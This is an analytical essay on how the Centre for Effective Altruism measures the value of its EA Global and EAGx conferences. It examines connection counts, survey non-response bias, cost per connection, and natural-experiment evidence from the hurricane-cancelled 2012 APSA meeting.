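| EAGxCambridge, 2023 | 4,200 in all | 1,700 in all | 40% |
| EA Global, 2024 | 9.4 per attendance | 4.0 per attendance | 43% |

Oddly, the share is almost the same at an online conference open to beginners as at an EA Global full of people who hire. Perhaps about two in five new contacts really do look useful wherever people meet. Or perhaps people answer the second question by taking a bit less than half of their answer to the first. In that case, CEA could largely have guessed the impactful total from the ordinary one.

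For 2025, Li and colleagues reported how many people attended EA Global but gave no connection total. Li explained in the comments that CEA had prioritized other projects over maintaining its public dashboard, which used to show connections. A colleague who had just joined to build up CEA's evaluation work said that measuring career changes and donations was a top priority. No connection total for 2026 seems to be available either, though Solar expected that year's London conference to have the highest attendance of any EA Global so far.

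CEA's *10 years of EA Global* (2025) claims over 155,000 "meaningful connections reported by attendees" from more than 18,000 attendees since 2018, or about 8.6 each. If CEA used its usual formula, attendees didn't report all of these connections, because the total includes CEA's estimate for people who didn't respond.

### The people who don't answer

CEA has said that its totals are probably too high, because people who throw themselves into a conference are more likely both to make connections and to fill in the survey. The size of the error depends on two things. Let *r* be the share of attendees who respond, and let *k* be the number of connections a typical non-respondent made as a fraction of what a typical respondent reported. Then

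true total / reported total = *r* + *k*(1 − *r*)

*A reflection on EA Global London* records 523 survey responses from 1,596 attendees in 2025, so the response rate *r* is about 0.33. If the other 1,073 people each made half as many connections as the average respondent, the true total would be 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 66% of the total estimated from the respondents' average. CEA hasn't published a total for that conference, but if the respondents had averaged 9.4 connections, as in 2024, CEA would have reported about 15,000 when the true number was nearer 10,000.

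| Response rate | If non-respondents made 80% as many | If they made 50% as many | If they made 20% as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% (London 2021, in person) | 95% | 87% | 79% |
| 39% (London 2021, online) | 88% | 70% | 51% |
| 33% (London 2025) | 87% | 66% | 46% |
| 20% | 84% | 60% | 36% |

Nobody knows *k*, but CEA has one piece of evidence. In 2021 it offered free books to attendees who completed the survey, and those who had answered earlier, without this encouragement, didn't report more connections than those who answered later. If reluctant respondents resemble people who never respond, *k* may be close to 1. However, 26% of in-person attendees ignored the survey even when offered a book, and they might include most of those who had a bad experience at the conference.

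CEA thinks the measure still allows some comparison between years and events, since a constant error cancels out, but the error won't cancel if the response rate changes. In-person attendees reported 10.2 connections at London 2021 and 9.4 at the 2024 conferences, a fall of 8%. If *k* was one half throughout, and the 2024 surveys had the same response rate as London 2025, the true averages were 8.9 and 6.2, a fall of 30%. This is only an illustration, but CEA could rule it out by publishing the response rate beside each total. In 2023, CEA said that 20% to 50% of attendees usually answer the survey.

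CEA could measure *k* directly by picking 50 non-respondents at random and phoning them until nearly all had answered. The sample would be too small to give a precise average, but it would show whether non-respondents typically make eight connections or two.

### Four awkward connections

Even if everyone answered honestly, 27,000 connections wouldn't mean 27,000 useful introductions.

The formula counts the meeting between the physicist and the policy researcher twice if both list each other, and once if only she lists him, which seems more likely when one person asked for help and the other gave it. When a share *m* of all reports comes from pairs who list each other, the number of separate pairs is the total multiplied by (1 − *m*/2). For 2024, that gives 27,000 pairs if no report was mutual, 18,900 if 60% were, and 13,500 if all were. Treating 27,000 as the number of relationships formed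 could therefore overstate it by a factor of two, though counting a mutual tie twice is defensible because either person can now ask the other for something. CEA could estimate *m* by asking a sample of attendees to name their connections, then checking how often both people named each other.

Two interpretability researchers in Berkeley might meet for the first time at EA Global. If they work on the same problem a few streets apart, a colleague would probably have introduced them within months. The conference only made them meet sooner, yet their connection counts as much as the physicist's with someone she would never have met in Warsaw. To adjust for this, CEA would need to estimate the chance that each connection would have formed anyway. OllieBase's analysis includes connection totals labelled "counterfactual", but he adjusted them only for the chance that the event would have taken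 place without CEA's support. He also asked attendees how likely the results they described would have been without the event, but he used their answers to score those results, not to correct the connection counts.

Connection counts measure how many people attendees would feel comfortable asking for a favour. A commenter on CEA (2023) compared the question to asking children at the end of summer camp how many of their new friends they plan to stay in touch with, and thought the number would probably be much lower even a month later. A member of CEA's events team replied that they do ask again a few months later, and that the number is, surprisingly, about the same. This is a good reply to the concern that attendees are just carried away at the end of the event, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the connections, because people can feel comfortable asking for a favour for years without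 asking.

The commenter proposed waiting a year and then asking how many favours people had requested from those they met. Used alone, that measure would undercount useful connections, because the physicist may not need the policy researcher's help for another three years. Another reader suggested collecting the names of new connections in one year's survey and asking in the next how many had proved valuable, which would catch some help that came without a request.

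The last case matters most for hiring. One contact who leads someone to a job can be worth more to that person than fifty people who would read their blog post. Suppose an ordinary connection is worth one point and a rare one is worth 50. A conference that produces 10,000 ordinary connections scores 10,000 points. One that produces 8,000 connections, of which 50 are rare, scores 7,950 + 2,500, or 10,450. Under CEA's formula, the second conference would score 20% lower than the first, even though its connections were worth slightly more in total.

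OllieBase found some evidence that a few outcomes account for much of an event's value. He scored attendees' written accounts of what came out of each event, and the top three stories made up between 20% and 55% of an event's points. He acknowledged that this was partly a result of his scale, which gave the best kind of outcome 50 times as many points as the least valuable. Counting only impactful connections does little to capture these differences, because someone who might one day mention a vacancy counts the same as someone who becomes a co-founder. EAGxCambridge's organisers also noted that people generally don't know how impactful a given connection is.

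OllieBase's combined measure gave 40% of the weight to ordinary connections, 20% to impactful ones and 40% to the scored outcomes. He trusted the ordinary count most because people gave nearly the same number twice. That consistency makes it less likely that attendees were guessing, but it doesn't make the count a better measure of jobs or research.

### More people, more connections

Under this formula, adding attendees almost automatically raises the estimated number of connections. In 2021 CEA raised the in-person capacity of the London conference from around 500 to 1,000, and estimated that the decision had added about 3,900 connections. To get that figure, CEA assumed that 500 people would have made the same average number of connections as 900 did.

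An experienced attendee objected that doubling the number of junior people mostly adds connections between junior people. Senior people might also have to talk to more newcomers before finding a good match, so the total number of connections could rise while the number of meetings that lead to work fell. The attendee had found the average participant noticeably less promising than in previous years, but said this might be partly because the attendee had become more senior. CEA largely agreed that it was counting the quantity of connections and not their quality. It added that about 80% of attendees had reported an important professional connection, such as a possible job or collaborator, roughly the same share as at earlier conferences. If the share held steady while attendance grew, more people made such a connection, though respondents again judged for themselves what counted as "important".

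If CEA admitted every applicant, its connection total would almost certainly rise, even if an expert on plant-based meat found the event less useful. Labenz wrote in *10 years of EA Global* that CEA had stuck to its view of what leads to impact "rather than opening the floodgates just to improve a metric". CEA's decision to keep its disputed admissions bar is some evidence that it doesn't treat the total as the goal.

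SEADS, a Swiss group of data analysts within the movement, studied an online EA Global in 2020 and found no significant differences by gender, age or ethnicity in the number of new people attendees could reach out to. Only about 120 respondents stated their gender, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Likelihood to recommend

CEA's other main score is likelihood to recommend (LTR). Attendees rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend EA Global to a friend or colleague with similar interests, and CEA averages their answers. London 2025 scored 9.07, which CEA called its highest ever for an EA Global. The in-person half of London 2021 scored about the same, 9.1 to one decimal place, but that conference's online half scored 8.1, which would have lowered a combined average.

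With 523 responses, chance alone would rarely move the 2025 average by more than about 0.15. The people who didn't respond are a bigger worry. If their average would have been 8, the average for everyone would have been 8.35, which is still a good score but not a record.

LTR is also hard to interpret. SEADS found that it didn't closely track overall satisfaction, which some surveys recorded on a scale from 1 to 5, although CEA had expected it to. In 2018, the San Francisco conference had higher satisfaction than London (3.98 against 3.51) but lower LTR (8.21 against 8.44). For in-person events, answers about community, such as feeling welcome or meeting new people, were more closely related to LTR than answers about talks or food. But models based on the rest of the survey explained only 13% to 21% of the variation in people's LTR scores, and SEADS cautioned that the links it found might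 not be causal.

LTR and connections can also move in opposite directions, so organisers can't reliably infer one from the other. At EAGxAustralia, connections rose from 1,941 in 2022 to 2,134 in 2023 with almost the same attendance, while LTR fell from 9.3 to 8.5.

CEA's events team has said that LTR doesn't closely track an event's overall value. Events that reach many new people often score highly, possibly because first-timers are excited to be there. This is a serious limitation when judging an event as a job market, because a hiring manager who finds her next researcher but ends the weekend exhausted may give a lower score than a student who meets nobody useful but feels at home for the first time.

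### "Six times as valuable"

CEA also asks attendees to compare a conference with how they would otherwise have spent the time. In 2024, they rated EA Global about six times as valuable, and EAGx about five to six times. *10 years of EA Global* reports five to six times for the whole period since 2018, with some estimates as high as 15, and says the comparison is with attendees' "best alternative use of time".

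An average of such ratios can mislead. If nine people say three times and one says 33 times, the mean is six, although nobody gave that answer, and the median is three. CEA's figure may be a mean or a median.

A ratio also depends on how valuable the alternative was. A student who would have watched television might value that weekend at 1 and EA Global at 10, which is a ratio of ten and a gain of 9. A research lead who would have finished a grant application might value the two at 20 and 40, which is a ratio of only two but a gain of 20. Inviting the student would do more to raise CEA's average ratio, even though the research lead gains more and might also have a job to offer.

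The respondents had all chosen to attend, and many had just spent a good deal of money and a day on a plane to get there. Their answers compare only different uses of their own time and leave out what CEA spends on each place, so a figure of six doesn't mean a sixfold return on CEA's money.

### Who is missing from the scores

Only attendees can rate a conference, and people put off by one usually won't be in the next year's survey. The person who went to three EA Globals and never wanted to attend another because of the scheduled meetings could have lowered the average score at most three times. Once they stopped attending, the average would rise slightly even if CEA changed nothing.

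The figures exclude people whom CEA turned away. In 2021, CEA rejected or waitlisted some very strong applicants for London because it lacked room even after doubling the in-person event, and it worried that the process had harmed some of them. Their experiences could not affect the 9.1. EAGxNigeria rejected 474 applicants, none of whom could lower its LTR. An organiser who admitted only people who had loved the last conference would probably get a very high score.

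When a conference works as a job market, it also affects people who don't attend. If the London team hires the physicist because of her conversation with the policy researcher, all three may rate the conference highly. The candidate who would otherwise have got the job won't know why she didn't, and surveys of attendees won't include her.

CEA could at least hear from the people it rejects, as Constance Li proposed in 2022. It might ask whether they would recommend applying to a friend with similar interests. Many would give low scores out of disappointment, so CEA wouldn't learn much from the average alone. But it could include a short explanation in a random half of the rejections, then compare the two groups' answers and how many people in each applied the next year.

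## Follow-up surveys and cost-effectiveness

The physicist from Warsaw would fill in her feedback form within days of EAGxBerlin, possibly before the London team had answered the policy researcher's email. To learn what comes of such introductions, CEA relies on a follow-up survey three or four months later, which about 5% to 10% of attendees answer. The three EA Global conferences of 2024 had 2,870 attendances, so that rate would give about 140 to 290 replies.

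### Who answers after three months

A low response rate can make a count of success stories too low and an estimate based on the average response too high. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attendees find work through a conference, and 20% of them answer CEA's survey, compared with 6% of the other attendees, because they have good news to report. CEA would receive 67 replies, ten of them about a new job. Counting those ten would miss 40 of the 50 successes, but applying the share among respondents to all attendees would suggest that 15% had found work, three times the true share.

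The average could also be too low, if people who have just started a job are too busy to answer. At a small conference, the result also depends on luck. If three people at an EAGx found jobs and each had a 10% chance of replying, there would be a 73% chance that CEA heard from none of them.

Later surveys would catch results that take longer to appear. One forum user said that many of the most valuable changes they had made came years after they first met someone at a conference. OllieBase replied that attendees already struggle to remember conversations after three to six months, and that a third survey after a year might tire people. The forum user then suggested adding a question about earlier conferences to the survey people fill in right after an event. This would take almost no extra effort, but it would reach only people who keep attending.

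### How CEA scored the events of late 2022

CEA's most detailed public attempt to put a price on results dates from 2023, when OllieBase compared the cost-effectiveness of EAGx conferences and small retreats. In February and March he surveyed about 500 people who had attended one of five EAGx conferences or seven retreats in the second half of 2022. Most of the retreats were for people who organise effective altruism groups.

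He first asked the organisers what they would have done without CEA's support. From their answers he estimated that about 16% of the value of the EAGx conferences and 35% of the value of the retreats would have come about anyway. He thought both figures were too low, because some organisers seemed unaware of other funders.

He then read what attendees had written about the results of the event and scored each answer:

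| What the attendee reported | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting a project in one of the movement's causes | 50 |
| Getting a job, internship or full-time grant at a related organisation | 20 |
| Shifting focus to one of the causes | 10 |
| Meeting a collaborator for later work | 5 |
| Meeting someone who inspired them to take an opportunity or cause more seriously | 1 |

He reduced each score according to the attendee's own estimate of how likely the result was without the event. A job that someone had an even chance of getting anyway would earn ten points instead of 20. He extended the average score to all attendees, took off the part that would have happened without CEA, and divided the cost by what remained:

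cost per point = *C* / [*N* × *S* × (1 − *f*)]

Here *C* is the cost, including staff and organisers' time, *N* is the number of attendees, *S* is their average score after the first reduction, and *f* is the share that would have happened without CEA. EAGx cost about $3.14 million and produced 2,573 points, or about $1,219 per point. The retreats cost $203,000 and produced 119 points. He made similar calculations for connections.

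| Cost to CEA | EAGx | Retreats | Retreats relative to EAGx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per attendee | $880 | $1,573 | 1.8 times |
| Per connection | $152 | $310 | 2.0 times |
| Per impactful connection | $378 | $797 | 2.1 times |
| Per point | $1,219 | $1,711 | 1.4 times |

At $1,219 a point, each job that someone would not otherwise have got cost CEA about $24,000. One of the highest-scoring answers came from an EAGxSingapore attendee who said they would never have received funding for independent alignment research without the event. But the cost per job depends on the scoring scale, and OllieBase acknowledged that he might give different scores if he repeated the exercise. He was about 75% confident that EAGx was more cost-effective, with a best guess of 1.8 times and a plausible range of 0.7 to 3.

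The discount for other funders explains most of the gap in cost per point. Without it, a point would have cost roughly $1,020 at an EAGx and $1,110 at a retreat, based on his average discounts. Retreats cost much more per person, but their attendees scored more points each.

The two groups also responded at different rates. About 90% of the replies came from EAGx attendees, which suggests that about 450 of 3,568 EAGx attendees replied (13%), compared with about 50 of 129 retreat attendees (39%). If people with good news are more likely to reply, the EAGx average is probably more inflated than the retreat average.

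The EAGx figures may also include the online EAGxVirtual, although it is not among the five conferences listed. The EAGx average of 7.1 connections matches the average of five conferences at the in-person figure of 7.8 and one at the online figure of 3.7. An online place cost only $50 to $80, so including those places would make in-person EAGx conferences look cheaper than they were. If a quarter of the 3,568 attendees were online, an in-person place cost about $1,150, not $880. In-person attendees made more connections, though, so the cost per connection would rise only from $152 to about $175.

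### Capping the highest scores

A reader worried that the 1-to-50 scale might by itself have produced the result. OllieBase then lowered every score above 5 to 5, which changed 18 responses, all from EAGx attendees, and removed about a quarter of EAGx's total points. With this change, EAGx cost $1,639 per point and retreats cost $1,724, a difference he called probably not significant. The retreat figure had changed only because of exchange rates.

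If the discount for other funders is dropped as well, retreats are more cost-effective, at roughly $1,100 a point compared with $1,400. However, with a cap at 5, a new job scores no higher than meeting a possible collaborator. OllieBase defended giving jobs and new teams a lot of weight because CEA wants its events to produce them. The original scale makes more sense for judging these events as a job market, even though a handful of answers then decide the result.

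No retreat respondent scored above 5, but the sample was too small to conclude much from this. About 4% of EAGx respondents scored above 5, and if the rate were the same for retreats, there would still be a 13% chance that none of 50 respondents did. One more job credited entirely to a retreat, once extrapolated to non-respondents, would have cut the retreats' cost per point from $1,711 to about $1,340.

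Other readers doubted that the retreats were typical. The Dutch effective altruism group had held several for at most €260 a person, excluding its own staff time, and participants made an average of 4.6 connections each. That is at most about €57 per connection, far below the figure for either kind of event in the study. Another reader, who had been to about five EA Global and EAGx conferences, said that six months later there was almost nobody he had met there whom he would ask for a favour, but that he still considered nearly everyone from a retreat a decade earlier a friend.

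### Connections or learning

OllieBase used the same survey to ask what attendees had gained. He sorted their written answers into 11 categories, and new connections came up most often, followed by learning about careers and causes. When he merged the categories into five, learning came up more often than connections, although the survey had specifically asked people how their connections had been valuable.

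He concluded that learning was a large source of value but that organisers should perhaps still concentrate on connections. People can read about careers and causes online, but they have few other places to meet so many members of the movement. This argument is reasonable for general knowledge, but less so for learning that leads to a job. The physicist learned about the London team through a new connection, so her answer would fit both categories.

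The analysis also counted how often people mentioned each benefit but did not measure how valuable it was to them. Many people may learn something useful from a talk while only a few meet a future employer.

### A survey with a comparison group

All these surveys ask attendees what a conference did for them, and people who enjoyed the weekend may give it too much credit. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) tried to avoid this in *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes*. They were on the committee for EAGxAustralia, held in Melbourne in September 2023. They asked people about their recent behaviour and current views, without mentioning what the conference had done, and asked the same questions again about six months later.

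For comparison, they surveyed people who hadn't come, mostly from the conference's mailing list and effective altruism groups on Facebook. About 42% of each group dropped out before the second survey, which left 38 attendees and 40 others. The estimated effect of the conference on each answer is

(attendees after − attendees before) − (others after − others before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a scandal or a change in the economy.

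Of the 20 numerical measures, 19 showed no significant effect. They included how many events people had attended, how important effective altruism was in their lives, which causes they favoured, and how recently they had applied for a grant or for a job at an effective altruism organisation. Fodor and Tidmarsh said they could rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures.

Donations were the exception. Attendees gave A$43 more than before and non-attendees A$1,263 less, a difference of A$1,306. But only the first survey asked about the months around the end of the Australian tax year, when some people make their whole year's donations. Without the donors who seemed most affected by this, the difference fell to A$341 and was no longer significant. Fodor and Tidmarsh attributed the result to the wording of the question.

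One of the null results is hard to reconcile with CEA's preferred measure, the number of new connections. Before the conference, attendees knew an average of 12.9 people in the movement well enough to ask a favour, which is almost CEA's definition of a connection. By CEA's method, the conference produced 2,134 new connections, or about seven for each of the roughly 300 people accepted. If those ties had lasted and nothing else had changed, the average six months later should have been about 20, but the survey found no significant rise. Perhaps some ties had lapsed, or people give a rough total that barely changes when they meet someone new. These totals are also unreliable. One person in the comparison group reported 200 such people in the first survey and 100 in the second.

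The question about job applications couldn't detect much change either. Respondents reported when they had last applied, on a scale from never to within the past day. Someone who had applied three weeks before each survey would get the same score both times, even if the conference had led to the second application.

The study also had low statistical power. A researcher calculated in the comments that it had only a 22.8% chance of detecting an average change of 0.2 on the scales for attitudes and behaviour. A change of that size could mean that one attendee in five had moved up a level, for example from reading the forum monthly to reading it weekly. The study would need about 200 people in each group to detect it 80% of the time.

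Rare successes are even harder to detect. If 2% of attendees got a job because of the conference, there is a 46% chance that none of them would be among the 38. OllieBase made a similar point in his reply, writing that CEA was mainly hoping for concrete changes of plan and thought that much of an event's value came from a few cases. He called the null result useful but didn't expect it to change CEA's view of how events work. He found it interesting that donations and connections showed no lasting effect, because CEA aims to increase both.

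Other readers objected to the comparison itself, which works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference. The groups were different from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for the others, and had applied for jobs much more recently. People may also sign up for a conference when they are unusually enthusiastic. If their enthusiasm would normally have faded, a conference that kept it steady would appear to have done nothing. One of the researchers accepted that this was the biggest weakness of the analysis, but thought it unlikely that fading enthusiasm and the conference's effect would cancel out so closely on so many measures.

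Fodor and Tidmarsh's study therefore gives some reason to doubt that EAGx changes the typical attendee very much, but provides little evidence about how many people it helps into jobs. They recommended that a larger conference take about 60 borderline applicants and admit half of them at random. The two groups would then be comparable, but with only 30 people in each, the trial would have even less statistical power than the Melbourne survey, so CEA would have to pool applicants from several conferences. The Melbourne study cost about A$10,000, including the researchers' time, so money needn't be the main obstacle.

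### What a place costs

CEA has much firmer figures for costs than for results. The net cost in this table is the total cost minus ticket income and attendees' donations.

| Conferences | Gross cost per attendee | Net cost per attendee |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global, 2023 | About $2,000 | About $1,900 |
| EA Global, 2024 | About $1,600 | About $1,300 |
| EA Global London, 2025 | – | About $850 |
| EAGx in person, 2023 | – | About $845 |
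| EAGx in person, 2024 | – | About $580 |

CEA saved a lot on venues and food. In London it spent $1.7 million on these for about 1,500 people in 2023, and $800,000 for about 1,400 people in 2024. In Boston it kept the same venue and saved more than $260,000 by dropping two dinners, cutting back on snacks and negotiating a lower price. Attendees also contributed about $675,000 in 2024, up from $282,000.

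EAGx is cheaper than EA Global partly because its organisers can use university buildings. Few venues can hold an EA Global, and those that can usually require their own caterers and a minimum spend. Herbert's *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* reports a cost of €387 for each of 517 attendees, down from €586 at the Dutch conference the year before. Attendees made an average of ten connections, at about €39 per connection.

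The fall from $1,300 to $850 exaggerates the savings in 2025, because it compares three conferences with one, London, which was already cheaper than the American conferences. The Bay Area event in 2024 cost about $1,900 per person. Li and colleagues report that the cost per attendee fell at all three EA Global conferences in 2025, so there were savings, but their size is unclear.

### What a connection costs

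With net costs of about $1,300 for each of 2,870 attendances, EA Global cost CEA about $3.73 million in 2024. Dividing this by the 27,000 connections and 11,500 impactful connections that CEA reported gives

$3.73 million / 27,000 ≈ $138 per connection

$3.73 million / 11,500 ≈ $324 per impactful connection

Based on the gross cost, the figures would be about $170 and $400. These are averages, and an extra attendee probably costs less than $1,300, because CEA has to pay for the stage and much of the venue anyway.

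The calculation may also leave out some of CEA's spending. *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023) counted only direct costs, and estimated that staff salaries, software and office space would add about 25%. If the 2024 figures leave out the same things, the net cost per connection was closer to $180. If CEA's connection total is too high because keener attendees were more likely to answer the survey, the true cost per connection is higher still.

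Attendees' own time and money may be the largest omission. CEA acknowledged in *A reflection on EA Global London* that the hours attendees put into travel, preparation and the conference always exceed its team's hours. Suppose an attendee spends 30 hours, worth $30 each, and pays $400 for travel and a hotel. That extra $1,300 doubles the cost of her connections to about $277 each. For a senior researcher whose time is worth $100 an hour, each connection would cost about $500. None of this comes out of CEA's budget, but the field loses hours that the researcher could have spent on research or on reading applications.

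Counting attendees' time matters most when comparing online and in-person events. EAGxVirtual cost CEA between $14 and $22 per connection, about a tenth of the in-person figure. But if an attendee's time is worth $30 an hour, the 15 hours she spends online are worth $450. She makes fewer than four connections in that time, which adds over $120 to the cost of each. Online events may still be good value, especially for someone who can't get a visa, but their advantage is much smaller than CEA's costs alone suggest.

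Even a correct cost per connection would not give the cost of a hire. If one EA Global attendee in 100 got a job that would otherwise have gone to a clearly weaker candidate or stayed empty, CEA would have spent $130,000 net for each such job in 2024. If one in 20 did, the cost would be $26,000. CEA has published nothing that settles which figure is closer, and both leave out everything else the conference achieved.

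### About 2,700 people in high-impact jobs

CEA now also tracks careers without a survey, using public LinkedIn profiles to identify people's jobs. Li and colleagues counted about 2,700 people who held what CEA considers a high-impact job in 2025 and had engaged with one of its programmes in the previous three calendar years. The 2024 total was about 2,250. The 2025 figure includes an estimate for the end of the year because a problem at CEA's data supplier cut off the information in November.

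This avoids the problem of people who don't answer surveys, but it covers far more than conferences. Clicking on a link in CEA's newsletter is enough to count as engagement. An engineer who joined an AI safety team through an advertisement but had once opened an article from the newsletter could be among the 2,700. No published breakdown shows how many of them had attended EA Global or worked on AI safety.

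Li and colleagues say they don't credit CEA's programmes with all these careers. Other organisations also train and advise the same people, and some would have found such jobs on their own. A job may also lead to a conference, because CEA invites people from relevant organisations to EA Global. Of the 450 people added in 2025, about 30% were professionals who already had high-impact jobs when they first engaged with CEA. Most of the remaining 315 or so used a programme first and found the job later. That order is necessary for a programme to have caused the move, but it doesn't show that it did.

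The count also leaves out people whose work is valuable but hard to recognise from a job title, people whose main contribution is money, and anyone whose last contact with CEA was more than three years earlier. CEA thinks the 2025 figure mostly reflects its programmes in 2023 and 2024, because it takes time to get a job.

CEA's best guess in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) is that its cost-effectiveness rose substantially in 2025, because participation grew by 20% to 25% while like-for-like spending grew by 0.4%. This follows only if the additional participants gained about as much as earlier ones. CEA says in the same report that it still needs better evaluation to judge its overall cost-effectiveness.

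CEA could learn more from the LinkedIn method by applying it to the applicants it narrowly admitted to EA Global in 2023 and those it narrowly rejected. Many of them will have public profiles, so CEA could compare the two groups' jobs three years later without a survey. Those narrowly admitted were probably slightly better candidates to begin with, but the comparison would still be much fairer than one between attendees and a mailing list.

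## Natural experiments on conference attendance

Ambitious and well-connected people are more likely to attend conferences, and also more likely to find good work without them. Comparing attendees with people who didn't attend can therefore overstate the effect of a conference, an error called selection bias. The physicist from Warsaw, for example, applied to EAGxBerlin because she already wanted to test AI models, while her colleague had no such plan and didn't apply. If she works in AI safety a year later and her colleague doesn't, the conference may have made no difference, because she was always more likely to end up there.

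Comparing attendees with people who stay away can badly misstate a conference's effect. In an invented example, 2,000 people are curious about AI safety, and half of them are determined. Whether or not they attend a conference, 30% of the determined people and 10% of the others find a job in the field within a year. If 600 of the determined people attend and only 200 of the others, 25% of attendees will find a job, compared with about 17% of those who stay away. The conference seems to raise people's chances by half, even though it had no effect. The error can also run in the other direction, since people who already have friends at AI safety organisations have less reason to attend.

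Researchers can avoid the problem when an accident keeps people away from a conference they had planned to attend, because ambition then has nothing to do with who misses it. Economists call such an accident a natural experiment. Without one, researchers can compare attendees with very similar people who stayed away.

### The meeting that Hurricane Isaac stopped

The American Political Science Association (APSA) expected some 6,000 people at its annual meeting in New Orleans, which was due to open on 30 August 2012 (Williams, 2012, *Hurricane crashes APSA conference*). It cancelled the meeting less than 48 hours before the opening because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. It had published the programme well before the storm formed, so anyone could look up who would have taken part.

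Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used that programme to estimate how many collaborations never happened. For comparison, they chose the Midwest Political Science Association, which holds a conference of similar size and format every April. Its 2012 meeting had ended months before the storm, so the cancellation couldn't have changed who went. They collected 17,467 names from both associations' programmes for 2009 to 2012 and calculated

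(APSA 2012 − APSA 2009–11) − (Midwest 2012 − Midwest 2009–11)

Fodor and Tidmarsh used the same method for EAGxAustralia, but their attendees had chosen to go and most of their comparison group hadn't. Here, both groups had signed up for a conference.

Campos and colleagues checked participants' earlier publications and collaborations to test whether the two conferences were otherwise changing in parallel, and found no sign of a shift in 2012. They also examined a campaign to boycott the New Orleans meeting because Louisiana refused to recognise same-sex marriages. About half of the petition's 1,109 signatories were in their data, and only 30 signatories had registered for New Orleans. The others would have distorted the comparison if they had gone to the Midwest meeting instead, but the researchers found no evidence that they had.

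Campos and colleagues counted a collaboration if two people in the same programme later wrote a paper together. The paper could be a working paper posted one to three years after the conference or, for the 2012 meetings, an article published in 2015 or 2016. They ignored earlier papers because the coauthors had probably done most of the work before the conference. They also excluded pairs who were due to present a paper together there.

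Across all eight conferences, 15.6% of participants went on to write with somebody else in the programme. The cancellation lowered that share by about 2.4 percentage points, which Campos and colleagues describe as a fall of 16%. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 0.7 and 4.1 points. Equivalently, holding a conference raises a participant's chance of such a collaboration by about 18%.

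A simpler count of pairs suggests that the storm prevented 76 collaborations, or one for every 55 people in the programme. EA Global attendees, by contrast, report more than nine connections each. Two people can be willing to do each other favours without ever writing a paper together, so a count of connections can be much higher than a count of joint work.

### Who lost a co-author

The table gives the change for different kinds of co-author, after adjusting for participants' earlier publications and collaborations.

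| Later wrote with someone in the programme who was | Share of participants, all conferences | Change after the cancellation (points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a different institution | 12.1% | −2.0 | Yes |
| At the same institution | 5.8% | −1.0 | No |
| Presenting on the same broad theme | 4.9% | −2.4 | Yes |
| In the same session | 1.8% | −0.1 | No |
| A new co-author | 14.1% | −1.7 | Yes |
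| An existing co-author | 3.4% | −0.8 | No |

The clearest loss was between institutions, which makes sense because people at the same university can meet on any weekday. The loss among people who work on the same theme was about half the usual number. But the programme lists co-authors who may never have planned to travel. When Campos and colleagues counted only people with a definite role at the conference, the loss between institutions remained clear, but the losses for shared themes and new co-authors could have been due to chance.

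Collaborations were most likely to survive the cancellation when both authors worked at large institutions. The physicist has no AI safety colleagues nearby, so their collaborations would be among the least likely to survive.

Missing the conference didn't noticeably reduce the number of papers people published. People in the cancelled meeting's programme published slightly fewer papers with each other (0.024 fewer per person) and slightly more with people outside it (0.018 more). Either change could be due to chance, but together they suggest that some people who missed the chance to meet a co-author in New Orleans found one elsewhere.

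The replacements may have been less suitable. When people from the cancelled programme published together, their work appeared in journals about five places lower in a ranking of 149, and was nine percentage points less likely to reach the top quarter. Campos and colleagues think a conference helps people find better partners outside their usual circle. They measured how often a researcher's co-authors had also written with one another, which normally falls in the years after a conference. For APSA participants, it fell less after the cancelled 2012 meeting than after any of the three previous meetings.

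That fits Granovetter's argument about bridges between clusters, because a conference is one of the few places where two researchers with no mutual friends can meet. But the same measure varied at least as much between Midwest meetings, even though no storm interrupted them. In a more careful estimate, the effect was significant only when people who had attended both conferences in the same year were excluded.

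### The job interviews that Isaac cancelled

The APSA meeting was also a job market, where universities held first interviews before inviting candidates to campus, much as economists did at their January meeting. The storm stopped those interviews too, yet the share of candidates who found an academic post that year was exactly the same as in the years before and after. Slightly fewer got faculty jobs, and slightly more got temporary research posts.

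This is the closest either Isaac study comes to evidence about hiring, and it suggests that a hire made through a conference is not necessarily a gain from the conference. The universities had posts to fill and could presumably interview people by phone instead. When the number of jobs is roughly fixed, cancelling a conference may change who gets them but not how many people are hired.

The comparison is limited because it covers everyone on the job market, including people who never planned to go to New Orleans. It also can't measure whether universities hired people who suited them less well, and it provides little evidence about jobs that exist only because two people met.

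### Downloads and citations

*The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2020), a companion study, tracks the papers on the cancelled programme. It uses download and citation counts for 29,142 papers from the same eight conferences.

Within four years, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had at least one citation. De Leon and McQuillin estimate that the share would have been 5.7 percentage points higher if the meeting had taken place, so presenting a paper would have raised its chance of being cited by about 39%. The papers also lost about five downloads each, a large loss given that the average paper had nine.

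The citation estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to about 11 points. Comparing papers by the same author raises the estimate to nine points. Restricting the data to closely matched papers from the two conferences gives estimates of five to nine points, but these could be due to chance.

After the cancellation, APSA mailed printed programmes to all participants, so they could still look up each other's papers or write to one another. The study therefore measures what people lose when they have a list of names and topics but no meeting. EA Global attendees would be in roughly the same position if they had the spreadsheet of attendees but had to stay at home.

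De Leon and McQuillin considered whether presenting might help by making the audience aware of a paper they would otherwise have missed, or by leading the author to improve and finish it. Newcomers seem to have benefited mostly in the second way. After the meeting was cancelled, authors with no publications became less likely to be cited at all. The lost citations would not have come mainly from people on the programme, which suggests that people not hearing the talk was not the main cause. Papers from the meeting were also about six percentage points less likely to be online two years later, so some authors may have given up on them.

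Established authors lost citations mainly from people in their own session, such as the other speakers and the discussant, who comments on the papers. Their work was presumably already good enough, but they missed a chance to advertise it. Authors at the ten highest-ranked universities showed no clear loss of citations.

Sharing a session with highly cited academics may also help a paper. Papers lost about 15 points when their session would have had such academics both presenting and leading the discussion, compared with nine points when it would have had none in any role. For most outcomes, though, the difference between kinds of session was small enough to be due to chance.

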